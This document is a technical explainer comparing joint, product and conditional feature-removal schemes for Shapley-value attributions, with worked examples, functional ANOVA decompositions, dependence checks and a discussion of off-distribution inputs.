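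A lender required to tell applicants the main reason for a decision would name a different reason under each scheme. This example uses the strongest possible dependence, since two fair coins can't have a covariance above ¼. Weaker dependence narrows the range of coefficients that produces a reversal.

### What the scores add up to

Because Shapley scores sum to the prediction minus the base value, the differences between the two sets of scores sum to minus the gap in base values:

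Σ_i [ φ_i(v_joint) − φ_i(v_product) ] = −D(∅)

In the coin example this is 0.80 − 1.05 = −0.25. D(∅) doesn't depend on the input being explained, so the total difference is the same for every prediction, and only its division among the features can vary.

The joint base value is the model's average prediction on the baseline data, but the product base value generally is not. People often take a positive total to mean that the prediction is above average, which can be wrong under product removal. In the coin example, the input (0, 0, 1) has a prediction of 0.6, which is below the data's average of 0.8. Its scores sum to −0.2 under joint removal but to +0.05 under product removal. A chart of product scores is therefore mislabeled if its starting line is called "average prediction".

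Comparing the two base values is a quick check that only requires running the model on the baseline rows and on shuffled copies of them. If the average outputs differ by more than sampling noise, the two schemes give different scores for every input.

The scores can still differ when the averages agree. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃ with standard normal features, where x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₁ is independent of both. The base value is 0 under both schemes, because x₁ averages 0 and is independent of the rest. At the input (1, 1, 1), keeping only x₁ leaves the average of x₂x₃, which is 0.9 under joint removal and 0 under product removal. The two schemes give the same value for every other set of kept features.

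| | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Score of x₃ | 0.18 | 0.33 |

x₁'s score changes the most, although x₁ is the only feature that isn't correlated with any other. At (−1, 1, 1) the nonzero gap would be −0.9 instead, so the base values, which average over x₁, show no gap. It is safer to repeat the comparison with some features kept at their values in the input being explained, especially features that the model combines with a correlated pair.

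### Functional ANOVA

These examples all turn on interactions, and statisticians have a standard way of separating interactions from the effects of single features. *Functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance applied to a function) writes the model as a sum with one term for each set of features:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The constant f_∅ comes first, followed by a *main effect* for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to a term for all d features.

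This split isn't unique without a further rule. Effects can move between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019, *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*). For example, x₁x₂ looks like a pure interaction, but it equals (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1, which also has two main effects and a constant.

Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 version for independent features settles this by requiring each term other than the constant to average zero over any one of its own features. The terms are then uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) gives the explicit formula, which in terms of coalition values is

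f_u = Σ_{T ⊆ u} (−1)^{|u| − |T|} v(T)

For a pair of features, the interaction term is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is what the two add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it, so a feature gets all of its main effect, half of each pairwise interaction it is part of, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

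Product removal produces this split even if the real features are dependent. Herren and colleagues note that the functional ANOVA reading works with dependent features as long as the analyst averages over an independent distribution, which the analyst can do by averaging over each feature separately. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) describes a fast approximation of Shapley values that uses a functional ANOVA of this kind, with each feature's marginal distribution.

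The split also gives a general formula for the gap. Let f_u be the terms under product removal, and average each of them over joint draws instead:

1. A term whose features are all kept has a fixed value, so it is the same under both schemes.
2. A term with exactly one removed feature averages zero under both, because the average needs only that feature's marginal distribution.
3. A term with two or more removed features averages zero under product removal but not necessarily under joint removal.

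So D(S) is the average, over joint draws, of the terms that contain at least two removed features. For f = x₁x₂, the only such term is (x₁ − E[R₁])(x₂ − E[R₂]), and its average is the covariance of R₁ and R₂. The two schemes can differ only if the model combines removed features that are also dependent in the data.

The bike-rental model in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) shows why both conditions matter. They found a strong interaction between the hour and whether the day is a working day. But working days and days off both have 24 hours, so in hourly data the two features are almost independent, and their interaction should add almost nothing to the gap between the schemes. They also found a weaker interaction, with temperature mattering slightly more in the afternoon. Afternoons tend to be warmer, so this interaction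 may add more to the gap than the stronger one.

### How dependence changes the split

Under joint removal, the alternating formula still gives terms that add up to the prediction, and the Shapley value still divides them equally. These terms, called *Harsanyi dividends* in game theory, exist for any value function. But when features are dependent, the terms lose their ANOVA interpretation because they no longer have to average zero or be uncorrelated. Herren and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier versions of their paper blurred this distinction.

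Hiabu and colleagues worked out the joint-baseline version for f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardized features and correlation r. The main effect of x₁ is x₁ − 2r, and the interaction is 2x₁x₂ + 2r. Their example input is (1, −0.7) with r = 0.3. Setting r to 0 in the same formulas gives the product column in this table.

| | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0 |
| Main effect of x₁ | 0.4 | 1 |
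| Main effect of x₂ | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Score of x₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score of x₂ | −1.7 | −1.4 |

Both versions add up to the prediction, −1.1. Compared with product removal, joint removal raises the constant by D(∅) = 0.6, lowers each main effect by 0.6 and raises the interaction by 0.6. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so its attribution changes by −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, or −½ D(∅).

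Hiabu and colleagues call the joint score of 0 for x₁ "quite misleading", because the feature clearly affects the output. Its main effect of 0.4 cancels its share of the interaction, −0.4. Product removal avoids the cancellation at this input but not at (1, −1), where x₁ scores 0 because its main effect is 1 and its share of the interaction is −1. Hiabu and colleagues propose reporting main effects and interactions separately, which works for either scheme. Their R package glex computes these terms under the joint scheme for tree-based models, including xgboost models.

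A third version keeps more of the ANOVA interpretation when features are dependent. Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) required each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller sets of its own features. The terms then have no general closed formula, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes computing them as "a difficult and open problem". The paper uses the TreeHFD algorithm, which estimates the terms from a data sample with tree ensembles.

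For f = x₁x₂ and two jointly normal standardized features, the terms are still simple enough to work out by hand:

| Term | Product | Joint | Stone and Hooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | r | r |
| Main effect of x₁ | 0 | −r | r(x₁² − 1)/(1 + r²) |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0 | −r | r(x₂² − 1)/(1 + r²) |
| Interaction | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ + r | the remainder |

In the last column, x₁ has a main effect that varies with its value. If r is positive, a large x₁ usually comes with a large x₂ of the same sign, so x₁ alone helps predict the product. This agrees with *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), which treats x₁x₂ as a pure interaction only if the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Joint removal also puts the correlation into the main effects, but only as a constant.

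Dividing the Stone and Hooker terms equally among their features gives another set of scores. At the input (2, 0) with r = 0.9, the two features score 0.54 and −1.44, whereas product removal gives both features 0 and joint removal gives both −0.45. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that every such decomposition corresponds to a value function whose Shapley values match the equally divided scores, and that every value function corresponds to such a decomposition. The choice of removal scheme therefore determines what counts as a main effect.

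The name "functional ANOVA" doesn't identify the scheme either. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses "marginal fANOVA" for the joint version, while the functional ANOVA in *PDD-SHAP* is the product version. Main effects from the two versions can differ for the same model and data, as they do in the table for x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂.

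## Checking what each scheme assumes about dependence

Removed features can depend on the kept features and on one another. In the four-row pay table, for example, workers with long hours have low hourly rates and large bonuses. Suppose the analyst keeps the hours at 40 and removes the rate and the bonus. Conditional removal uses only the row with 40 hours, so the replacements are always a rate of 10 and a bonus of 60. Joint removal ignores the 40 hours but still pairs each rate with the bonus from the same row. Product removal also ignores the hours, and it can pair any rate with any bonus.

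| Scheme | Dependence between kept and removed features | Dependence among the removed features | Matches conditional removal for every model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Broken | Kept | the removed features, as a group, are independent of the kept ones |
| Product | Broken | Broken | the removed features are also independent of one another |
| Conditional | Kept | Kept | (always) |

Joint and product removal give the same result if the removed features are independent of one another or don't interact in the model. For example, rate and bonus don't interact when hours are fixed at 40, so both schemes give an average pay of 1,030, while conditional removal gives 460.

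These conditions apply to one coalition at a time, but Shapley scores use every coalition. For the schemes to match on all of them for every model, the features must be mutually independent. For joint and product removal, this follows from the empty coalition, which removes every feature, so the joint distribution must equal the product of the marginals. For joint and conditional removal, each feature must be independent of all the others together, so we can factor the joint distribution one feature at a time into the same product.

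The first section's argument that joint removal assumes less than product removal therefore holds for a single coalition but not for a full set of scores. A weaker assumption also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose x₃ is a fair coin flip (0 or 1), and x₁ and x₂ are fair flips that are independent when x₃ = 0 and equal when x₃ = 1. For f = x₁x₂ with x₃ = 0 kept, conditional and product removal both give ¼. Joint removal gives ⅜ because it includes a dependence that exists only when x₃ = 1.

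### How to check the data

A correlation matrix is the usual first check, but it misses some kinds of dependence, such as the one between x₁ and x₂ = x₁² in the previous section. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a data set with two independent standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, and an engineered feature x₃ = x₁x₂. All three pairwise correlations are zero, although x₁ and x₂ determine x₃.

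This dependence affects the scores. For the model f = x₃ and the input (1, 2, 2), joint and product removal give x₃ the whole score of 2. Under conditional removal, keeping x₁ and x₂ reveals x₃, so the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are ⅓, ⅓ and 4/3.

Correlating transformed features can reveal more. In this data set, the squares of x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, because x₃ tends to be far from zero when x₁ is. But checking pairs can't rule out dependence, because features can be independent in pairs and still dependent as a group, like the three coin flips in the previous section.

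Checking every subset of 20 features for dependence would take more than a million tests, including 190 for pairs and 1,140 for triples. A shorter route is to train 20 models, each predicting one feature from all the others. Kumar and colleagues mention this kind of prediction as a way to measure how much information a feature contains. If each feature is independent of all the others together, then all the features are mutually independent, by the splitting argument above.

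The prediction models should be flexible, such as boosted trees, because a linear regression would not find x₃ = x₁x₂. Dividing each feature into bins and predicting the bin instead of the average also helps, because features can be dependent even when the average doesn't change. For points spread evenly around a circle centered at zero, for example, the average horizontal position is 0 at every height, even though each height allows at most two positions. The analyst can then compare the accuracy on held-out rows with the accuracy after shuffling the target column. A failure to predict is weaker evidence of independence than a success is of dependence, particularly with few rows.

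Most tables of real data will probably fail this test, so it is more useful to check how much the dependence matters for the model at hand. For joint and product removal, the previous section compared average outputs on real and shuffled rows. For joint and conditional removal, a simple check is to keep one feature and compare the average prediction for background rows that already have the kept value with the average prediction after writing that value into every row. A large difference means that the two schemes give that coalition very different values. The check works best for features with few distinct values, since otherwise too few rows match.

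### Independence as an approximation

Joint and product removal both combine the kept values with replacements that ignore them. People justify this in two incompatible ways.

Conditional removal can be seen as the goal, and the other schemes as approximations that are easier to compute. Lundberg and Lee justified joint removal this way in their 2017 SHAP paper. Covert and colleagues interpret product removal the same way, along with replacing features with their column means, which additionally assumes a linear model. *shapr* (2025), the paper on the software package for conditional removal, warns that joint removal can be misleading when features are highly dependent, partly because it runs the model on implausible combinations of values (the subject of the next section).

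Covert and colleagues back this reading with a result about what they call *consistency*. They interpret a coalition value as a prediction from partial information. If f(x) estimates the probability of an outcome Y given all the features, v(S) should estimate its probability given only the kept ones. For any distribution of inputs q, the rules of probability require

P(Y | x_S) = Σ_r P(Y | x_S, r) q(r | x_S)

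where r runs over the possible values of the removed features. The first factor in the sum is the model's output for a composite input, and the second is the probability of the replacement values given the kept ones. The right side is therefore conditional removal under q. Covert and colleagues prove that no other way of removing features from a given model is consistent with q, both for classifiers and for regression models that estimate an average. If q is the true data distribution, this is ordinary conditional removal.

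Product removal passes the same test with a different q, one that has the same marginals as the data but makes all the features independent. Under this q, the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones is the product of the removed features' marginals. Product removal therefore gives the coalition values that conditional removal would give if the features were independent.

The values from joint removal may not be consistent with any distribution. The moving company's model from the earlier sections recommends only men who lift well. Under joint removal, its coalition values are 0.5 with nothing kept, 0.5 with "male" kept and 0.9 with "lifts well" kept. If these are probabilities, half of all applicants are men who lift well and half of the men lift well, which is possible only if every applicant is male. But the third value means that 10% of good lifters are women. Under product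 removal, the first value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the contradiction disappears.

This is at most a weak reason to prefer product removal over joint removal, because consistency with *some* distribution is a low standard. Replacing every removed feature with zero also meets it, since the zeros form a distribution. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not make a prediction correct. The standard matters only to someone who wants v(S) to be a prediction of the outcome from partial information. Covert and colleagues say other schemes may be preferable for users who care more about how the model calculates its output.

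### Independence as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead that joint removal already computes the right quantity, and that replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional average makes SHAP worse.

Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ dependent, and all three affect an output Y. In cases where x₁ happens to be high, x₂ and x₃ may be unusual too, so the average of Y in those cases partly reflects *their* influence. If someone sets x₁ to a high value, x₂ and x₃ keep their usual distribution. In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose work on causality Janzing and colleagues use, the average after setting x₁ is

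E[ Y | do(X₁ = x₁) ] = Σ E[ Y | x₁, x₂, x₃ ] p(x₂, x₃)

with a sum over all values of x₂ and x₃, or an integral if they are continuous. The observed average would have p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) instead.

Janzing and colleagues apply this to a model in the following way:

1. They distinguish a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the model. Normally the two are equal.
2. Only the entered values cause the output. Here Y is the model's output, not an outcome in the world.
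3. The analyst sets the kept inputs to x_S and lets the other inputs take their values from a randomly chosen person, as usual.
4. Those other inputs then follow their natural joint distribution, so the average output is E[ f(x_S, R) ], as in joint removal.

None of these steps assumes that the real features are independent, because the analyst makes the kept inputs independent of the others by setting them. An experimenter does much the same by assigning patients to a treatment at random.

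Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe joint removal as an intervention under a causal graph with no dependencies between features. That condition would matter for interventions in the world, where a worker who changed to 40 hours a week might also get a different hourly rate. But typing 40 into the hours field does not alter the rate field, so Janzing and colleagues don't need to assume anything about the causal relations between the real features. The scores therefore describe only the program's behavior, and can't be used to predict what would happen if the worker changed their hours.

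Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's tree explainer has moved in this direction, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, using simulated normal features and 10,299 rows of smartphone activity data. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the joint score for a linear model. Joint removal came closer to this value than conditional removal did, but conditional removal could not have come closer under that definition. The experiments also provide no evidence for joint over product removal, because the two give identical scores for a linear model.

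### The "male only" model

Merrick and Taly's second model for the moving company is simpler and makes the disagreement easier to see. It ignores lifting and recommends every man and no women. The applicant data are the same as before (50% men who lift well, 40% men who don't, 10% women who don't), and the applicant is again a man who lifts well. The scores below are Merrick and Taly's, and the coalition values follow from the data.

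| Scheme | Base value | Keep "male" only | Keep "lifts well" only | Score of "male" | Score of "lifts well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Product | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All the good lifters in the data are men, so under conditional removal, keeping "lifts well" raises the average output from 0.90 to 1. Lifting then gets a score of ½ (1 − 0.90) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.05. Under joint and product removal, the replacement value for sex does not depend on lifting, so the average stays at 0.90.

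If joint and product removal are treated as approximations to conditional removal, lifting's score of zero is an error caused by wrongly assuming independence. If the analyst is intervening on inputs, zero is correct and the conditional score of 0.05 is wrong. Merrick and Taly take the second view and warn that the conditional scores would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because sex and lifting receive equal scores even though the model decides by sex alone.

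Suppose instead that the company switches to a model that recommends everyone who lifts well and ignores sex, and the model rejects a woman who doesn't lift well. The base value is 0.5 and her prediction is 0. Joint and product removal both attribute −0.5 to lifting and 0 to sex. Conditional removal attributes −0.25 to each, because no woman in the data lifts well, so knowing her sex is enough to predict the rejection.

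Someone worried about indirect discrimination might want to see that −0.25, but an auditor can find the problem more directly by comparing recommendation rates for men and women, which requires no attribution method. The new model recommends 56% of the men and none of the women.

### Why an unused feature scores zero

The zeros in the "male only" table are an instance of a general property, which Merrick and Taly call *Insensitivity*. A feature i is unused if changing it alone never changes the model's output, for any values of the other features. Such a feature scores zero whenever the replacements come from a fixed baseline distribution, meaning one that is the same for every coalition. The proof has four steps:

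1. Take any reference input r and any set S that does not contain i.
2. The composite inputs for S and for S ∪ {i} are identical except in feature i, which is r_i in one and x_i in the other. The model ignores feature i, so f gives the same output for both.
3. This holds for every r, so averaging over the baseline distribution gives v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S).
4. Every difference in the Shapley formula for feature i is then zero, and so is the score.

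The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the baseline distribution, so it covers joint, product, uniform and fixed-baseline removal. It fails for conditional removal at step 3, because adding feature i to the kept set changes the distribution of the replacements for the other features.

A program that reuses the same draws for S and S ∪ {i} gives an unused feature a score of exactly zero, however few draws it takes. If it draws new replacements for each coalition, sampling noise can make the score slightly different from zero.

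The converse is false, as the canceling effects in the previous section showed. The definition of "unused" is also strict, because it covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur. Suppose two columns B and C are always equal in the data. A model that uses B and an otherwise identical model that uses C make the same prediction for every real person. But joint and product removal give all the credit to B for the first model and to C for the second, while conditional removal divides it equally between B and C for both.

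### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither reading is right in general. They call joint removal *true to the model* because only features the model uses can get a nonzero score, and conditional removal *true to the data* because features that carry the same information share the credit.

Their main example is the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normal features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is additive, so joint and product removal both give scores of 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation r and x₁ is independent of both, conditional removal works out as follows:

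- With only x₂ kept, x₃ has an average of r, so v({2}) = 2 + 3r.
- With only x₃ kept, x₂ has an average of r, so v({3}) = 3 + 2r.
- With both kept, v({2,3}) = 5.

The scores of x₂ and x₃ are then 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. At r = 0.9 they are 2.45 and 2.55, so a feature with a coefficient of 2 gets almost the same credit as one with a coefficient of 3. As r approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tried this on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Joint removal gave BMI no credit, but conditional removal gave it some, at the expense of the other features, because BMI correlates with them. They suggest that conditional removal could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded,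 although they add that a correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it.

They then compared the schemes on two tasks, the first of which was helping rejected loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the joint ranking. But setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which again is the joint score on that scale. The test confirms that joint scores predict the effect of editing the model's inputs, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature while the others stayed the same.

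The second task was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukemia patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. They trained a lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 at every point in the list than ranking them by joint scores. Joint removal gives a score of zero to any gene the lasso ignored, even if that gene is one of the 40.

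Part of that disadvantage came from the model. When they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the model divided credit among those features, and joint removal could reflect this. An analyst who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore achieve some of that by changing the model instead of the removal scheme.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends interventional scores for debugging, where the question is how the prediction changes when someone sets an input to another value, and conditional scores for questions about how the expected prediction changes when someone learns a feature's value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* also treats conditional removal as the relevant scheme for finding which features carry information about the prediction in the data.

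Covert and colleagues add a psychological argument for conditional removal. When people imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently, they tend to change a surprising detail into a more plausible one. Conditional removal similarly favors replacements that are plausible given the remaining features. This is a reason to think people would find such explanations natural, but not that the scores describe the model correctly. Covert and colleagues also describe their review of the psychology as far from comprehensive.

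### Objections to both schemes

Kumar and colleagues argue that both types of scheme have problems. Joint and product removal run the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training, so the scores depend on behavior that may be unrelated to what it learned. Conditional removal avoids this but requires a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2^d sets of kept features. The analyst has to estimate these distributions with additional models, whose errors affect the explanation.

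They also point out that conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), the model is f = A × B, and the input is (1, 1). Each feature scores 0.375. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B, and leave the model unchanged. Kumar and colleagues' formulas for this case give these conditional scores:

| | A | B | C |
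|---|---|---|---|
| Without column C | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| With column C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

A now scores higher, although neither A nor the model has changed, and B and C together score less than B did alone. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking copy, two auditors of the same model could report different numbers just because one of them included C. Joint and product removal give C a score of zero here and don't change the other scores. But if the model used C instead of B, both would give B, the sensitive feature, a score of zero.

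One way to address this problem is to add causal knowledge. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which count only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, B always comes first, and C gets no credit because it adds nothing after B. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

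In medicine, the causal order of features is sometimes known. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied relapse-free survival in 845 colorectal cancer patients. Adding gene data to a model that already includes tumor stage often improves its predictions only slightly, which can make the genes look irrelevant even though they may act through stage. The researchers therefore count only orderings in which the genes come before disease state, which leaves three of the six possible orderings of genes, disease state and one confounder.

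This correction needs conditional removal. If a model uses only disease state, conditional removal still gives the genes credit for their indirect effect, because keeping them changes the expected disease state and therefore the average prediction. Under joint or product removal, the genes score zero in every ordering because the model doesn't use them. van de Wiel and colleagues conclude that anyone who accounts for the direction of effects should also account for the dependence between features. This is a strong case for conditional removal when the question is about the disease, as theirs is. A hospital that wants to know which entries in a patient's file produced a risk score would need joint or product removal.

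Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two schemes is not a flaw, since each suits a different purpose. This addresses the complaint that the schemes disagree, but both still have practical problems. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values explain models with interactions well even when all the features are independent, and no choice of removal scheme can resolve that doubt.

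### What the intervention argument leaves open

Most of the evidence for intervening on inputs supports joint and product removal equally. Both assign zero to the unused lifting feature, satisfy Insensitivity, and give the same scores for linear models.

The reasoning of Janzing and colleagues supports joint removal only because they set the kept inputs and leave the rest alone, so the removed inputs keep their dependence on one another. Product removal corresponds to a different experiment, in which the analyst sets the kept inputs, disconnects each removed input from its source, and gives it a separate random value. This too is an intervention on the model's inputs, and it also requires no assumption about the world. We can use causal reasoning to work out the result of either experiment, but not to decide which one "removing a feature" should mean.

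An analyst can choose between joint and product removal based on the comparison they want to make. Janzing and colleagues set out to explain the difference between a prediction and E[ f(X) ], the model's average output on real inputs. Joint removal fits this question because their experiment gives exactly this average when no inputs are set. Product removal starts from the average output when every input varies independently. It would be the right choice for someone who wants to know how the model responds to each input without the dependence between inputs in the data, for instance to obtain the functional ANOVA terms in the previous section.

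## Finding and handling inputs that could not occur

An *off-distribution input* is a composite input that the data-generating process would never or rarely produce. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose features include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Joint and product removal both run the model on such inputs and average the outputs into the scores.

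### Why the model's output there is close to arbitrary

Training selects a function that makes small errors on the training rows. In regions without rows, training has no errors to reduce, so the function's output there depends on how the learning algorithm interpolates or extrapolates.

The moving company's data, for example, contain no women who lift well. Let model A be the company's original model, which recommends only men who lift well, and let model B recommend everyone who lifts well. The two agree on every applicant in the data, so no test on such data could tell them apart. Their scores for a man who lifts well still differ under joint and product removal:

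| Scheme | Model A: "male" | Model A: "lifts well" | Model B: "male" | Model B: "lifts well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

Whether this is a fault depends on what the attributions are meant to explain. They should differ if the goal is to explain what each model does with any input, because model A rejects a woman who lifts well and model B doesn't. But the difference is a fault if the goal is to explain what each model learned from the data, because it comes from an accident of training.

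Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and two of them, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows, then ranked the features by permutation importance. The forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. Larger samples removed the distortion from weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones.

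The linear regressions ranked the features correctly in every case. The true relationship here was also linear, so extending a straight line past the data gave the right values, but this doesn't show that linear models are safe in general.

In a smaller simulation with 200 points, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is correlated with x₁. The points lie along a diagonal, so the corner with a high x₁ and a low x₂ is almost empty. Each tree in the forest predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, and a leaf that covers this corner must extend far enough to include some rows. In some trees those rows have high values of both features, and in others low values of both. The forest averages the trees, so lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high lowers the prediction, and x₂ looks important although it has no effect.

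These experiments permute one feature at a time, so the problem they reveal affects joint and product removal equally. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same objection and propose three replacements that limit how far inputs can move from the data.

### How much the scores can move

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove limits on how much attribution scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. They assume that the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves, and that it always stays between −B and B. Most neural networks satisfy the first condition for some L, but decision trees don't because their output jumps at each split.

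If the explained input moves by a distance Δ, the vector of d Shapley scores moves by at most

- 2√d × L × Δ under joint or fixed-baseline removal
- 2√d × (L + 2BM) × Δ under conditional removal

M is an upper limit on how quickly the distribution of the removed features can change as the kept values change. For two standardized normal features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M = 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and M = 5 at 0.99. Conditional scores can therefore be less stable between similar applicants, especially when features are strongly dependent. The limit for joint removal also applies to product removal, because the proof only requires that the replacements don't depend on the kept values.

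When the model changes, the comparison reverses, and conditional removal has the better guarantee. The scores move by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the old and new models' outputs, measured only on inputs that can occur for conditional removal but on all conceivable inputs for joint removal. Models A and B never differ on real applicants, so their conditional scores must match, but they differ by 1 on women who lift well, so their joint scores can differ.

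Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative. In this example, the limit for joint removal is 2√2 × 1, or about 2.8, but the joint scores move by only 0.07.

A more detailed result of theirs is more useful for comparing joint and product removal. Let Q be the share of composite inputs that fall inside some region, such as the set of inputs that can occur, and let ε be the largest difference between two models within it. For any way of drawing replacements, the two models' coalition values differ by at most

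εQ + 2B(1 − Q)

When "lifts well" is kept, joint removal pairs it with "female" in 10% of draws, so Q is 0.9. For models A and B, ε = 0 and B = 1, so the limit is 0.2, and the actual difference is 0.1. The lower Q is, the more the scores can depend on outputs that were never checked in training.

People can exploit this. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that based their decisions on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but ignored it for composite ones, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) recount in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. The sensitive feature received no credit in the resulting scores.

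### Does product removal produce more of them?

In *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) say that product removal is "even more likely" than joint removal to create off-distribution inputs, because it breaks the dependence among the removed features as well as their dependence on the kept ones.

We can test this with a categorical feature that has three equally likely values, A, B and C. Analysts often code such a feature as three columns, with a 1 in the column for the row's category and 0 in the other two. An input is valid if exactly one column contains a 1. Suppose the input being explained is in category A, so its columns are (1, 0, 0).

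| Columns kept | Valid under joint removal | Valid under product removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| A | 33% | 44% |
| B only, or C only | 67% | 44% |
| A and B, or A and C | 67% | 67% |
| B and C | 33% | 33% |

When no features are kept, joint removal copies a whole row, which is always valid. Product removal fills each of the three columns separately, with a 1 in a third of the draws, so the probability of getting exactly one 1, as a valid row requires, is 3 × ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9.

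When column A is kept, the other two columns must both be 0 for the input to be valid. Joint removal sets both to 0 only when it draws a row from category A, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it copies a second 1 into the input. Product removal sets both to 0 with probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, so here it produces fewer impossible inputs than joint removal. The gap grows with the number of categories. With ten, keeping the active column gives valid inputs in 10% of joint draws and 39% of product draws.

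Joint removal does worse in this case because it preserves the dependence between columns B and C. In real rows, zeros in B and C go together with a 1 in column A. With A fixed at 1, the replacements need to be zeros more often than they are in the full data, and separate draws produce a pair of zeros more often than whole rows do.

The claim still holds on average in this example. A Shapley calculation weights each number of kept columns equally. Including the full input, 78% of the inputs are valid under joint removal and 61% under product removal.

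Joint removal copies all the removed features from one real row, so unlike product removal, it can't break a rule that involves only those features. If a rule links kept features to one removed feature, the two schemes break it equally often. If it links them to several removed features, either scheme can break it more often than the other.

### Three checks

Each of these checks needs a sample of the composite inputs that the tool sends to the model. The logging function from the section on computing the scores can collect this sample.

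**Logical constraints.** The easiest check is to write down rules that every row must satisfy, such as that category columns sum to 1, a total equals the sum of its parts, and an end date isn't earlier than the start date, and then count the composite inputs that break any of them. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) extracts many such rules automatically from a database's structure, the query that produced the table, and the table itself. It finds columns determined by others by grouping the rows by one or two columns and testing whether another column is constant within every group.

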